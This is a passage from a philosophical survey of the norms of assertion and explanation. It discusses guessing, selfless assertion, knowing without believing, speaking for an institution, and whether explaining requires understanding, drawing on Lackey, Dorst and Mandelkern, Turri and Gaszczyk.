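None of these rules forbids telling people what they already know. Gaszczyk (2024), in *The Informativeness Norm of Assertion*, proposes one that does: "One must: assert that p only if p is not common knowledge." He points out that people criticise stale assertions ("Why are you repeating it? You know that I know that!") and try to head off the criticism with phrases like "Maybe you have heard it already, but". The rule requires people who assert things to supply information their hearers lack, just as the rule for questions requires people who ask in order to find out not to know the answer already. Speakers who want to bring up something familiar can do so in other ways, such as by saying "Just to remind you".

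A speaker who doesn't realise that her hearer already knows the answer breaks the rule by giving it, but Gaszczyk thinks she has an excuse. A harder case is an official who tells her superior that refugees benefit the economy more than they cost it. She knows this is true, but also that nothing she says will change his mind. Gaszczyk counts her statement as a real assertion but an improper one, because it can't pass on knowledge. Many people would think she was right to say it, though that may be because they admire her courage.

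Gaszczyk suggests combining his rule with the knowledge norm, so that speakers may assert something only if they know it and it is not already common knowledge. The truth norm fits his rule less well. Its defenders want a broad notion of assertion that covers everything people put forward as true, which for Weiner includes reminders, and Gaszczyk's rule would make every reminder improper.

The informativeness norm sets only a minimum. "Something electrical" and "faulty wiring" would both tell the neighbour something new, so the norm gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

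### Weighing detail against risk

More detailed answers are usually less likely to be true. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) describe how people who aren't sure of an answer balance detail against the chance of being right. In their main example, Latif must choose between four law schools. Going by past applicants, there is a 38 per cent chance that he will choose Yale, 30 per cent Harvard, 20 per cent Stanford and 12 per cent NYU. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses about where he will go. "Not Yale" is a strange guess, even though it is much more likely to be true than "Yale".

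They give a false guess a value of 0. The value of a true guess depends on R, the share of the complete answers that it rules out, and on J, a number of at least 1 that represents how much the guesser values detail. A true guess is worth Jᴿ. Since the guesser can't tell whether his guess is true, he multiplies this by P, the probability that it is:

expected value = P × Jᴿ

Suppose four candidates are standing in an election. Abbott has a 50 per cent chance of winning, Baker 30, Clark 15 and Davis 5. "Abbott" rules out three of the four complete answers, so R is 0.75. If J is 4, the answer scores 0.5 × 4^0.75, or about 1.41. "Abbott or Baker" rules out only half of them but is 80 per cent likely, so it scores 0.8 × 4^0.5, which is 1.6.

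| Answer | Probability | Share ruled out | J = 1 | J = 4 | J = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | 50% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 4 |
| Abbott or Baker | 80% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Abbott, Baker or Clark | 95% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.34 | 1.9 |
| One of the four | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When J is 1, detail adds no value, so the best guess is the answer most likely to be true. "Abbott" becomes a better guess than "Abbott or Baker" once J passes about 6.55. "Abbott or Clark" is never the best guess, because it rules out as many candidates as "Abbott or Baker" and is less likely to be true. Irrelevant additions also make a guess worse. "Abbott, and it's cold in London" rules out no more candidates than "Abbott" and is more likely to be false. In Latif's case, "Yale" is the best guess once J is above 10.25, so the best guess can be probably wrong.

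The best guess also depends on the question. If asked where Latif will go, one may guess "Yale", but if asked whether he will go to Yale, one should guess "no". Dorst and Mandelkern count this as a success for their theory, since people do answer this way. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) treats such pairs of answers as a problem, because a rational inquirer's answers should presumably fit together. Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, keep the trade-off between detail and probability but model it without assigning values to guesses as Dorst and Mandelkern do.

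### Guesses and flat answers

Dorst and Mandelkern propose that the basic rule of conversation is to say one's best guess about the question at hand. In *Assertion is Weak*, they defend this with everyday exchanges. Liam thinks it 55 per cent likely that John will bring Indian food for dinner, and when asked what John is bringing, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian." An organiser with 98 acceptances for a gala says that there will be 98 guests, though if each guest independently has a 1 per cent chance of not turning up, there is only a 37 per cent chance that all of them will come. People also answer the question "What do you think will happen in the race?" with "Joe will win", without adding "I think".

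One could object that these speakers are guessing or predicting, and that the knowledge norm applies only to flat assertions. Williamson says this about quiz contestants. Mandelkern and Dorst accept finer distinctions among speech acts, but they want a way of telling assertions from guesses that doesn't already mention the knowledge norm. Otherwise, the claim that assertion requires knowledge is true merely by definition. They also deny that "Joe will win" is short for "I think Joe will win", because one can add "but I don't know" to the longer sentence but not to the shorter one.

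They use a quiz to argue that the knowledge norm doesn't explain this oddity anyway. A contestant says she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War started, and the host tells her to guess. "The war started in 1760" is then a fine reply (though the usual date is 1756), but "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did" is still absurd. If the only trouble with the second reply were that she lacked knowledge, the first should sound equally bad. They tentatively suggest that speakers must act as if they were certain for the length of a single assertion, but admit that they don't know why there should be such a rule.

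Lotteries are still a problem for their view. "Did my ticket win?" has two complete answers, and "no" has a 999,999 in a million chance of being true. On their formula, "no" beats "either it did or it didn't" unless J is below about 1.000002, and someone who valued detail that little would hardly ever say anything. Their view therefore implies that the friend's flat "no" is an excellent answer and that you are wrong to resent it. Mandelkern and Dorst accept that such answers can be fine. When Miriam says that she has entered a lottery instead of saving for retirement, Lucy can reasonably tell her, "You're not going to win the lottery!" Miriam can reply that Lucy doesn't know that, but they point out that people can raise far-fetched doubts about almost anything, including where somebody parked the car. This is a reasonable defence of Lucy, who is giving advice, but it is less convincing for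 the friend, who seems to be reporting a result.

Even if guesses are a separate speech act, they still answer questions, and the quiz contestant answers properly without knowing. The guesser in the fire case may also have made a good guess. If he thinks four causes are equally likely, naming any one of them is the best answer once J is above 16. The neighbour can complain that he didn't tell her it was a guess, because she then can't tell his answer from the investigator's. People usually mark guesses with phrases like "I'd guess the wiring, but it's hard to say", which Dorst and Mandelkern take to signal how far the speaker has sacrificed safety for detail.

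## The view that an answerer need not believe the answer

The official in the fire case reads out a well-founded report while still thinking that somebody set the fire on purpose. If people believe whatever they know, she doesn't know that faulty wiring burned the house down, and the knowledge norm forbids her to tell the neighbour that it did. Yet many people would see nothing wrong with her answer. Someone who agrees with them could reject the norm and say that people may properly give answers they don't believe, or keep the norm and say that people can know things they don't believe, in which case the official may know the answer. The first position is about what people may say and the second is about what knowledge is, so an objection to one often doesn't apply to the other.

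### Selfless assertion

Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, rejects the norm. Her main evidence is what she calls selfless assertion, which has three conditions:

- The speaker does not believe the claim, for reasons that have nothing to do with the evidence.
- She is aware that all the available evidence supports it very well.
- Because of this, she asserts it anyway.

Her best-known example is Stella, a devout Christian who teaches fourth grade and believes in creationism. Stella admits that the scientific evidence against creationism is overwhelming and that she believes it on faith alone. But she thinks her duty is to teach whatever the evidence best supports, not to impose her religion on her pupils, so she tells them that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, which she doesn't believe. Another example is Sebastian, a paediatrician whose daughter was diagnosed with autism shortly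 after a vaccination. In his grief he has stopped believing that vaccines are safe, though he realises that his doubts probably come from the shock. When a patient's parents ask him about the rumours of a connection between vaccines and autism, he tells them that there is none.

Lackey thinks neither speaker deserves criticism as an asserter. She proposes the reasonable-to-believe norm, on which people should assert something only if it is reasonable for them to believe it and they assert it at least partly for that reason. Stella and Sebastian both satisfy this norm because their evidence supports what they assert, even though they don't believe it.

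Jonathan Kvanvig suspects that people approve of these speakers because they did the right thing overall, as a doctor does by not frightening parents away from vaccines. That isn't the same as asserting properly. In *Surprising Suspensions*, Willard-Kyle (2021) responds with a case in which the speaker does nothing admirable. Jimmy has good evidence that Santa Claus doesn't exist but can't quite stop believing in him, perhaps because he fears getting no presents. When his younger brother asks, Jimmy says, "There is no Santa." He may have been wrong to spoil the story, but his answer seems fine as an answer.

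The norm has more trouble with the sentences Moore called absurd. It is reasonable for Sebastian to believe that vaccines don't cause autism, and also reasonable for him to believe that he doesn't know this, since he is aware of his doubts. So the norm would permit him to tell the parents, "There is no connection, but I don't know that there isn't." It would also permit the friend to tell you flatly that your lottery ticket lost. Lackey accepts both results and deals with them by adding a second rule that speakers shouldn't say things they can reasonably expect to mislead their hearers about whatever matters in the conversation.

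Willard-Kyle thinks this rule is too demanding. Suppose that whenever a woman mentions her education, the men around her assume that she went to secretarial school, when she studied philosophy. She can predict the mistake, but it isn't her job as an asserter to correct it every time. He also argues that the friend's remark about the ticket misleads you because you expect the friend to have access to the result. If you expected only a reasonable opinion, the remark wouldn't mislead you.

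### Being in a position to know

Willard-Kyle's own rule is that people should assert something only if they are in a position to know it, a state he describes as "something like knowledge minus belief". His example is a hypochondriac who doesn't have flu. Several tests have found nothing wrong and his doctor has told him that he is in full health, but he can't bring himself to believe it. A calmer person with the same evidence would know that he was well. Someone is in a position to know something, then, if he could know it with the same facts and evidence but a different psychology. It must be true, and he must need no further enquiry, so someone who has never learned the capital of Estonia isn't in a position to know it merely because she could look it up.

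The rule agrees with the knowledge norm about Smith's directions, Jones's stopped clock, the lottery ticket and the lucky guess, because in each case the speaker lacks something besides belief. It also explains why Moore's sentences are absurd. As Williamson showed, nobody can know such a sentence about himself, so nobody is in a position to know it. Sebastian is, however, in a position to know each half of his sentence separately. If he believed that vaccines don't cause autism, he would know it, and as things are he can know that he doesn't know it. But no change in his psychology would let him know both at once. Willard-Kyle compares his position to that of an author who knows that every statement in her book is true but, given how often authors slip up, can't rationally believe that the book contains no mistakes.

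By this rule, Sebastian answers properly, but Stella may not. Willard-Kyle doubts that she is in a position to know that humans evolved, given her other beliefs. Sebastian's doubts are a temporary effect of grief, and it is easy to imagine him without them. Stella's creationism presumably affects what she thinks about many other things, and without it she would see the world quite differently. Willard-Kyle leaves open how much of a person's outlook to keep fixed, so his rule is least clear about Stella's case, the most famous example of selfless assertion.

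Defenders of the knowledge norm have a more general argument for requiring belief. Williamson and Ernest Sosa see belief as the inner counterpart of assertion, and think knowledge is the standard for both. Willard-Kyle replies that people mostly assert things to affect what others believe, so it would be surprising if the rule for assertion depended on what the speaker believes. He thinks hearers lose nothing if the speaker has the evidence without the belief, though philosophers dispute whether hearers can learn as much from such a speaker.

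### Is the teacher sincere?

Critics have tried to show that Stella isn't asserting something she doesn't believe. One suggestion is that she silently means "According to the theory, modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*", which she knows to be true. But if she meant that, she could naturally add "though I don't believe it", and the addition is jarring after the sentence she actually says. She would also have nothing to take back if the theory turned out to be false, since the longer sentence would still be true. The suggestion fits Sebastian even less well, because the parents want to know whether vaccines cause autism, not what a theory holds.

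In *Against selfless assertions*, Milić develops the related idea that speakers like Stella are *presenting* a claim, which is a different speech act from asserting it. This suits a lesson, where a teacher takes the class through set material. But if a pupil asks whether what she taught really happened, Stella has to answer somehow, and the same problem arises for that answer. Milić also considers treating selfless assertions as hedged. In *Are Selfless Assertions Hedged?*, Gaszczyk (2019) objects that Milić offers no clear way to tell hedged assertions from flat ones.

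The charge that Stella is insincere is harder to dismiss. If sincerity means believing what one says, the charge is correct. Lee thinks that someone in her position should begin with "Some think that". On one common definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false but wants others to believe, and this fits Stella well. It doesn't fit Sebastian if he merely has doubts. Unlike an ordinary liar, though, Stella is trying to give her hearers what the evidence supports. *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge* (2017) concludes that either people may assert things insincerely or sincerity doesn't require belief. On that account, someone who informs others has a duty concerning what she helps them believe rather than what she believes herself.

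Lee also argues that philosophers shouldn't base a theory of assertion on speakers who form beliefs regardless of the evidence, any more than they should base a moral theory on the actions of people with dementia. Tebben, in *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, describes a speaker who is harder to dismiss. Bruno is depressed and believes that his life will be full of frustration and sorrow. He knows that his illness causes this belief, but neither knowing this nor the evidence against the belief can change his mind. Guided by the evidence of his loving family and stable job, he still tells his wife, in an earnest effort to be truthful, that he has a happy future.

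Even if the critics are right about Stella, people may still be able to know things they don't believe. A liar usually knows the truth, and an examinee who writes "1603" doesn't mean "According to the textbook, 1603".

### The examinee who thinks he is guessing

Albert correctly dates Queen Elizabeth's death while thinking that he is only guessing. In Radford's original 1966 example, he is called Jean. *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, 2011) describes Jean as quite certain at first that he knows no English history. He is surprised to find that many of his answers are right, and concludes that he does know some.

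Radford thinks that Jean knew the dates all along, because he got them right by remembering them rather than by luck. As Radford put it, "He remembers, so he knows." But Jean had no confidence in the dates until he found out that he was right, so he doesn't seem to have believed them.

Gilbert Ryle had already suggested how this might be possible, although he didn't draw the conclusion. In 1949 he called "know" a capacity verb and "believe" a tendency verb. Someone who knows a thing *can* get it right, and someone who believes it *tends* to think and act accordingly. People can have a capacity without the tendency, like a juggler who can keep six balls in the air but drops them on most attempts. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel develop this idea with several new cases. In one, Ben learns from an email that a bridge on his route to work has closed, but the next morning he drives straight towards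 it. He could recall the closure, so he knows about it, but he isn't acting like someone who believes it.

The standard response to Radford, given by David Armstrong, was that Jean's case is too unclear to test a theory. Radford answered that it may be clear after all. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel point out that unclear cases can also be evidence. If knowing is a capacity and believing a tendency, there should be cases where someone clearly knows something but it is doubtful whether they believe it, and Jean's looks like one.

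Another possible reply is that Jean once knew the dates but has lost the knowledge, and keeps only a trace that influences his guesses. His later confidence doesn't refute this, because by then he has heard that his answers were right and could have relearned the dates. But the reply seems to make knowledge depend on feeling sure. A. D. Woozley had noted in the 1950s that if knowledge does depend on feeling sure, many candidates in oral examinations have received credit for knowledge they didn't have. It is hard to accept that a nervous candidate who had studied the subject and got everything right didn't know the answers.

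Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, argue instead that the examinee has a belief without being aware of it. They count as belief both what someone is consciously endorsing and information that she has stored and can draw on. Knowledge requires only the stored kind, since people know that 7 + 5 = 12 even when they are asleep. Their examinee is Kate, who memorised the date of Queen Elizabeth's death but panics when the teacher announces there is only a minute left. Her mind goes blank and she writes "1603", thinking it is a guess. Rose and Schaffer compare her to a carefully packaged glass, which is still fragile even though it doesn't break when something strikes it. Kate likewise still has the belief, and will probably recall the date once she calms down.

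This is a convincing account of Kate. Jean's case is more difficult, because he isn't panicking and might never recall the dates with any confidence by himself. But if Jean hadn't stored the dates, he wouldn't be remembering them, and Radford would have no reason to say that he knows them. So anyone who thinks that stored information is enough for belief will find a belief wherever Radford finds knowledge. The reply is weaker against Lackey, because Stella thinks clearly about evolution and rejects it, rather than temporarily losing access to a belief in it.

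### Thin and thick belief

Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2013), in *Belief through thick and thin*, distinguish thin from thick belief, a distinction that might apply to both Jean and Stella. Someone believes a thing thinly if she represents it as true and stores it as information. Thick belief requires more, such as being pleased that it is true, endorsing it emotionally, openly affirming it or acting on it. David Hume had thick belief in mind when he wrote that a distinctive feeling separates belief from imagination. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri argue that knowledge requires only thin belief, which Jean has.

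One of their examples resembles Stella's case. Stewart's parents taught him at home that the earth is at the centre of the universe, and he has always accepted what they taught him. At university he learns all the evidence that the earth goes round the sun, and he explains it perfectly in his final exam. He seems to believe this intellectually but not practically. If Stella is like him, she thinly believes that humans evolved. She may then know it, in which case the knowledge norm permits her to teach it and her case is not the counterexample to the norm that Lackey needs.

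But this would mean that Stella believes both that humans evolved and that they didn't, and Tebben finds it implausible that selfless asserters hold such contradictory beliefs. She may instead have stored the information that the evidence favours evolution, which a person can believe while rejecting the theory. (Whether she can explain the theory well is a question about understanding.) Lackey also stipulates that Stella doesn't believe what she says. Readers may feel that a teacher who behaved like this probably would believe it, but that doesn't show that Lackey's description is impossible.

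Whether Jean and Stella believe their answers depends partly on what belief is:

| What believing consists in | Jean, on the date | Stella, on human evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Consciously endorsing the claim | no | no |
| Having it stored as information | yes | disputed |
| A broad pattern of speech, feeling and action | mostly no | partly |

Schwitzgebel takes the last of these views in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, following Ryle. Stella acts in some ways like someone who believes in evolution, at least in class, so there may be no simple yes-or-no answer to whether she believes in it. *Knowledge Requires Belief* offers a compromise that distinguishes two notions of belief, often involving different degrees of conviction, and requires only one of them for knowledge. Jean could then believe the answer in the sense that knowledge requires, but not in the ordinary sense.

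Tebben thinks that knowing a claim requires a commitment to its truth, but not belief. Nor does it require acceptance, a willingness to use the claim as a premise in one's reasoning, which other philosophers had proposed in place of belief. On this view, Stella and Bruno have the required commitment and know what they assert, so they aren't counterexamples to the knowledge norm. But Moore's other sentence, "Dogs bark, but I don't believe that they do," is a problem for the view. Williamson explained why it sounds absurd by assuming that people believe whatever they know. If Tebben is right, Stella could know both that humans evolved and that she doesn't believe it, and she could tell the class both things in one sentence without violating the norm. Tebben would need another explanation of why that sounds absurd. Willard-Kyle wouldn't, because he keeps the assumption that knowledge requires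 belief.

### Answering for an institution

Stella and Sebastian both give their answers at work, which Sosa thinks explains why the answers seem proper. He distinguishes speaking in one's own person from speaking in a role, as "a mouthpiece for a deeper institutional source". In a toothpaste advertisement, the company, rather than the person who wrote the advertisement, asserts that the toothpaste will freshen your breath. On this view, it is Stella's school or the educational establishment that tells the pupils about evolution.

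Lackey objects that Stella differs from a speaker who knows only in lacking the belief. If that were enough to stop her from asserting anything, nobody could ever assert what they don't believe, and lying would be impossible. Tebben finds this unconvincing, since Stella also differs from ordinary speakers in that she is teaching a class. But roles can't explain every selfless assertion, since Bruno is simply talking to his wife. In Willard-Kyle's example, Sebastian overhears two parents on the street discussing vaccination and tells them that it has no connection with autism. His remark still seems proper, and would even if he were not a doctor but had studied the evidence carefully. Everyone who answers a question plays the role of an informant, so that role doesn't set him apart from ordinary speakers.

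The idea of a mouthpiece is more convincing for people whose job is to pass on information. Igor Douven describes an official who hears from a superior about a threat so terrible that he can't yet believe it. He still repeats the warning to the authorities who must evacuate the area. They need to know whether the source is reliable, and it hardly matters to them whether the official believes the warning.

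If the official with the fire report says "The fire service found that it was faulty wiring", there is no puzzle, because she believes and knows that this is what the service found. If she says simply "Faulty wiring" and is answering for herself, she may be worse placed than Stella, who teaches evolution because she recognises how strong the evidence is. An official who answers for herself but reads out the report only because her job requires it breaks the part of Lackey's norm that concerns a speaker's reasons for asserting something. If she is answering for the fire service, however, she needn't have any opinion about the report. When the neighbour asks how the service knows, she can point to the investigator's work. Her belief wouldn't make the statement any better founded if the service had no grounds for it.

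Applying the knowledge norm to the service would require an account of what it is for an institution to know something. Here, the investigator's knowledge of the cause may be enough. But suppose she has died and none of her colleagues believes her report. The service might still count as believing what is in its files if stored information is enough for belief, but it is hard to see how it could if belief also requires feelings and habits of thought. Lackey's and Willard-Kyle's rules are easier to extend to institutions because they depend on the answerer's evidence, not on whether the answerer believes the answer.

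The official's own belief matters when the neighbour asks something the report doesn't cover, such as whether anyone had a motive for burning the house down. The official then has no finding to pass on, and if she says what she thinks, the neighbour may mistake her private suspicion for the fire service's view.

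## The view that explaining requires understanding

The knowledge norm permits both the investigator and the child to tell the neighbour that faulty wiring burned the house down. But if the neighbour then asks how a damaged cable can start a fire, only the investigator can tell her. If a why-question calls for an explanation, and explaining takes more than knowing a fact, the child may not be in a good position to answer even the first question.

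Turri, in *Understanding and the Norm of Explanation*, proposes that an explanation should express understanding. He means explaining as something people do with words. (In another sense, the damaged cable explains the fire simply by having caused it.)

### Asking for explanations and declining to give them

Turri's evidence that explaining requires understanding closely parallels his evidence for the knowledge norm. People can request an explanation by asking "Do you understand why this fire started?", much as they can plead with a bureaucrat for an exception by asking "Are you authorized to make an exception?" Someone who can't explain the fire can decline by saying "Sorry, I don't understand it myself", whereas "Sorry, I get depressed when fires occur" would be irrelevant. When someone offers to explain, a hearer can say "I'm glad someone here understands why it happened", although the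 speaker hasn't claimed to understand. A hearer can also challenge the offer with "You understand why it happened?" or, more aggressively, "But you don't understand why it happened." If a speaker is accused of being in no position to explain the fire, he can fully answer the accusation by truthfully saying that he understands why it happened. A speaker sounds absurd if he offers to explain the fire while admitting that he doesn't understand why it started.

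"Know" would fit in nearly all these places. "Do you know why the fire started?" is at least as natural a request, and "I don't know why it happened, but I can explain why it happened" is just as absurd. The conversations therefore don't show that explainers need anything beyond knowing why. This doesn't trouble Turri, who thinks that understanding why something happened is a form of knowledge. He also derives his norm from three premises:

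1. One should assert only what one knows.
2. An explanation consists of one or more assertions that answer questions such as "why?" and "how?"
3. Understanding consists in knowing the answers to such questions.

If all three are true, explaining is a special kind of asserting, and understanding is the corresponding kind of knowledge. Someone who says that the fire started "because of a short circuit" expresses understanding if she expresses her knowledge that a short circuit caused it.

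Turri leaves open whether the norm is an exceptionless rule or only a strong tendency, and whether it separates permissible explanations from impermissible ones or good explanations from bad ones. He is also cautious about its origin. He thinks human assertion is a special case of animal signalling, but it is far from clear that animals typically tell each other why or how things happen.

### Whether understanding is a kind of knowledge

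Philosophers of science have mostly taken the third premise for granted. Peter Lipton, for example, described understanding as "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". Most epistemologists who had written about understanding by 2006 rejected the idea, and Grimm tried to answer two of them.

Linda Zagzebski argues that to understand something is to see how pieces of information fit together, and that the mind is directly aware of this connection. One can know something without knowing that one knows it, but on her view nobody can understand something without understanding that they do. Grimm replies with the example of a broken refrigerator. You find the light off and the inside warm, notice that someone has unplugged the cord, and think you understand why the refrigerator stopped. In fact a short circuit stopped it, and somebody unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. Everything seems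 to fit, but you don't understand why the refrigerator stopped.

Jonathan Kvanvig accepts that understanding requires truth, but thinks that, unlike knowledge, it is compatible with luck. Suppose you pick up an accurate book about why the Comanches dominated the southern plains, when most of the other books within reach are full of errors. Kvanvig says that you don't know what you read, because you were lucky to pick an accurate book, but that you understand it if you grasp how the facts explain one another.

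Grimm thinks that in such cases readers gain both knowledge and understanding or neither. They gain neither from a book whose author invented everything and happened to be right, but may gain both from a carefully researched book that they were merely lucky to pick. He borrows an example from John Hawthorne, in which six children each take a book at random and only one book correctly gives Vienna as the capital of Austria. Asked which child knows the capital, people pick the one with that book. They are much less willing to do so if that child has just read and believed twenty books full of falsehoods, and Grimm thinks they would be equally reluctant to say that such a reader understands.

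He also describes a blacksmith who likes to make it look as if his hammer shatters chestnuts. The blacksmith heats his anvil until a chestnut on it is about to burst, and grazes the chestnut with his hammer at that moment. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the blow does shatter the chestnut. Becky, who is passing, concludes that the hammer did it. She is right, but she would have drawn the same conclusion on any other day and been wrong, so she doesn't seem to understand why the chestnut shattered.

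These examples are good evidence that luck can undermine understanding as well as knowledge. They don't show that understanding is just knowledge, because it might require something beyond what knowledge requires. The fire case with the child tests that possibility.

Duncan Pritchard argues from the example of a child who hears from a reliable adult that faulty wiring caused a house fire. The child knows why the house burned down, but if the child has no idea how wiring could do that, it seems wrong to say that the child understands why. Pritchard (2014), in *Knowledge and understanding*, concludes that knowledge of causes is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. He regards understanding as a cognitive achievement, whereas the child's belief is true mainly because of what someone else found out. Alison Hills agrees that a correct belief about the cause isn't enough, and thinks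 understanding also requires abilities such as being able to explain the matter oneself.

Paulina Sliwa defends the opposite view in *Understanding and Knowing*. She argues that someone understands why something is so if and only if she has enough knowledge of why it is so. The investigator knows that current heated the damaged cable and that the cable set fire to the timber around it. The child knows neither, so Sliwa can say that the child just lacks enough knowledge. Her account also explains why understanding comes in degrees, since people can know more or less about why something happened. Palmira rejects Sliwa's account in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding* and argues, like Pritchard, that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. One difficulty for Sliwa's account is that the child could memorise the facts about current and timber and still not see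 how any of them leads to the next.

Grimm has a different way of keeping understanding within knowledge. He allows that grasping a connection may be a different mental act from the one that usually goes with knowing a fact, but he still counts understanding as knowledge. The child has accepted the sentence "Faulty wiring caused the fire" without grasping how the fire depended on the wiring. Pritchard also rejects later versions of this proposal. Both sides agree that the child is missing something, and much of the remaining dispute is about whether to call it "knowledge".

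Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, shows how to state the difference in formal logic. Let *p* be the fact that the house burned down, let *t : p* mean that *t* explains *p*, and let K mean that the person knows what follows. Then, in the earlier work on which Wei builds:

- she knows why *p* if there is some *t* such that K(*t : p*);
- she understands why *p* if there are some *t*₁ and *t*₂ such that K(*t*₂ : (*t*₁ : *p*)).

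In the fire case, *t*₁ is the faulty wiring and *t*₂ is whatever explains why faulty wiring explains the fire, such as the way a damaged cable heats up. The child has only *t*₁. Skow draws a very similar distinction between reasons why and reasons why those are reasons. Wei's new system has infinitely many levels. Level 1 is knowing why, which Wei counts as minimal understanding. Level 2 is ordinary understanding, and scientists usually reach some higher level. Ideal understanding means meeting the standard at every level. The standard people apply depends on the setting. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round may count as understanding the orbit in a classroom, but not in an astrophysics seminar.

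On Wei's scale, the child in the fire case has minimal but not ordinary understanding. If Turri's third premise is about ordinary understanding, the case refutes it and his derivation fails. If the premise is about minimal understanding, it may be true, but then his norm requires no more than the knowledge norm.

The conversational evidence could still support a more demanding norm. But that norm would forbid the child to say "Faulty wiring", which is an explanation by Turri's second premise, while the knowledge norm would allow the child to assert the same words. The child seems to do nothing wrong by passing on the cause and admitting, when asked, to not knowing how wiring starts fires. Turri could avoid this result by treating his norm as a standard for *good* explanations. The child's answer would then be acceptable, though a poor explanation.

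### Explaining what one doesn't believe

In *Helping others to understand*, Gaszczyk thinks the rule for explaining should concern the listener instead. He mentions a series of online videos in which experts explain a subject at five levels of complexity, first to children and finally to other experts. At the early levels, the experts simplify and sometimes say things they believe are false. They still seem to be explaining well, because they adapt what they say to their listeners.

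Gaszczyk compares three rules for explaining. The first, his restatement of Turri's, is that a speaker may explain something only if they understand it by means of what they say. He draws the second from Peter Achinstein, who defined explaining as "uttering something with the intention of rendering" a thing understandable. Under this rule, a speaker may explain something only if they intend their words to produce understanding of it. Gaszczyk's own rule is that a speaker may explain something only if their words put the audience in a position to understand it.

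To compare them, Gaszczyk adapts the case of Stella, the creationist teacher. In his version, Stella is an expert on evolutionary theory who rejects it but teaches it to biology students for a semester. Jane, an expert who believes the theory, teaches the same course and says exactly the same things. Both groups of students come to understand evolution. Gaszczyk concludes that Stella explains it properly, although he regards her as insincere. By Turri's rule, she doesn't explain it properly, because she rejects the theory and so doesn't understand evolution itself.

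However, Federica Malfatti distinguishes understanding a theory from understanding what it describes, and Stella understands the theory of evolution very well. She could answer her students' questions about it as fully as Jane could. The case is therefore good evidence that explainers needn't believe what they say, but it doesn't show that they can explain without any grasp of the material. Gaszczyk himself considers a teacher who reads a textbook aloud without understanding any of it. Her students may come to understand the subject, but he says she has arguably not explained anything, because she doesn't intend to explain. The same could be true of the official who reads out the fire report.

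To follow Gaszczyk's rule, speakers also need to judge what their listeners already know and what will confuse them, and experts often can't. If Jane gave her university lectures to young children, she would break the rule, even though everything she said was true and she understood it perfectly. The table also includes Bill, a primary-school teacher who deliberately simplifies the theory.

| What the rule requires | Jane's course | Stella's course | Bill's simplified lesson | Jane's lectures to young children |
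|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker understands | permits | forbids | forbids | permits |
| The speaker intends to produce understanding | permits | permits | forbids | permits, if she means them to understand |
| The words put the listener in a position to understand | permits | permits | permits | forbids |

There is some evidence that ordinary speakers also take the listener's understanding into account. In experiments reported in *Explanation classification depends on understanding* (Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo 2018), people were more likely to call something an explanation when it caused its recipient to understand. But this finding concerns what counts as an explanation at all. On Gaszczyk's account, an explanation that leaves the audience baffled is defective but still an explanation.

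### Explaining with falsehoods

Bill tells his pupils that human beings descended from apes. He knows the theory of evolution says that humans and great apes share a common ancestor, but thinks the simpler claim will help children more. Monica, who teaches physics, likewise presents Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons travel round the nucleus in circular orbits, although she knows they don't. Monica's case is the clearer example of a teacher saying something false, because biologists would class the common ancestor as an ape, so Bill's sentence is false only if "apes" means living apes.

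On Gaszczyk's reading, Turri and Achinstein treat understanding as factive, meaning that nobody can understand something by means of a falsehood. The first two rules in the table therefore forbid Bill's lesson, which Gaszczyk thinks is plainly wrong about ordinary teaching. Bill can't be silently adding "According to the theory of evolution", as some philosophers say Stella does, because the longer sentence would also be false. Warning the pupils that the explanation isn't true might only confuse them. In an unpublished experiment, Gaszczyk and Krogulska gave people stories about false explanations like Bill's. Participants were significantly more willing to say that the speaker lied when she wanted to deceive her listeners than when she gave the same explanation to help them learn.

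Gaszczyk concludes that understanding a subject isn't factive. He follows Catherine Elgin, who argues that science constantly relies on models and idealisations that nobody thinks are strictly true. Newton's theory of gravity postulates a force that physicists no longer think exists, yet it would be odd to say that Newton didn't understand gravity at all.

If false theories can provide understanding, something must still distinguish Bill from a teacher who uses creationism to explain the origin of species. Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers propose testing whether a theory is effective, meaning that it makes correct predictions, has successful applications or helps people develop better science. Newton's theory clearly meets this standard. According to Gaszczyk, Bill's version of evolution does too, since it gives better predictions than the claim that humans descended from frogs. He also cites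 research on physics teaching which suggests that learning Bohr's model first may help students understand more accurate models later.

A factivist can reply that the pupils understand only the true part of the lesson. When Gaszczyk explains why Bill does better than a creationist, he mentions that Bill's version includes evolution and a close relationship between humans and great apes, both of which are facts. The falsehood helps the children take in these facts, but their understanding needn't consist in believing it. Where they rely on the falsehood, it is likely to mislead them. A pupil who thinks that humans came from today's apes will be puzzled that apes still exist, and on that point she doesn't understand evolution. Grimm leaves idealisations aside, but refers to an account of them by Michael Strevens that fits Grimm's own view.

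The two sides are also partly discussing different things. Gaszczyk's claim is about understanding a subject, while Turri is concerned with why and how questions. Gaszczyk notes that philosophers generally take understanding *why* to be factive. If lightning had caused the fire, nobody would say that a helpful story about wiring had made the neighbour understand why the house burned down.

Even if the factivist is right about understanding, Bill seems to be explaining well, so a good explanation can contain a sentence that the speaker knows to be false. Anyone who accepts the knowledge norm and treats each sentence of an explanation as an assertion has to say that Bill breaks a rule. They could add that his reasons for breaking the rule outweigh it, as Williamson says of the man who shouts "That is your train". This is less convincing in Bill's case, because he isn't in a hurry and teachers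 simplify in this way every day.

### Passing on understanding by telling

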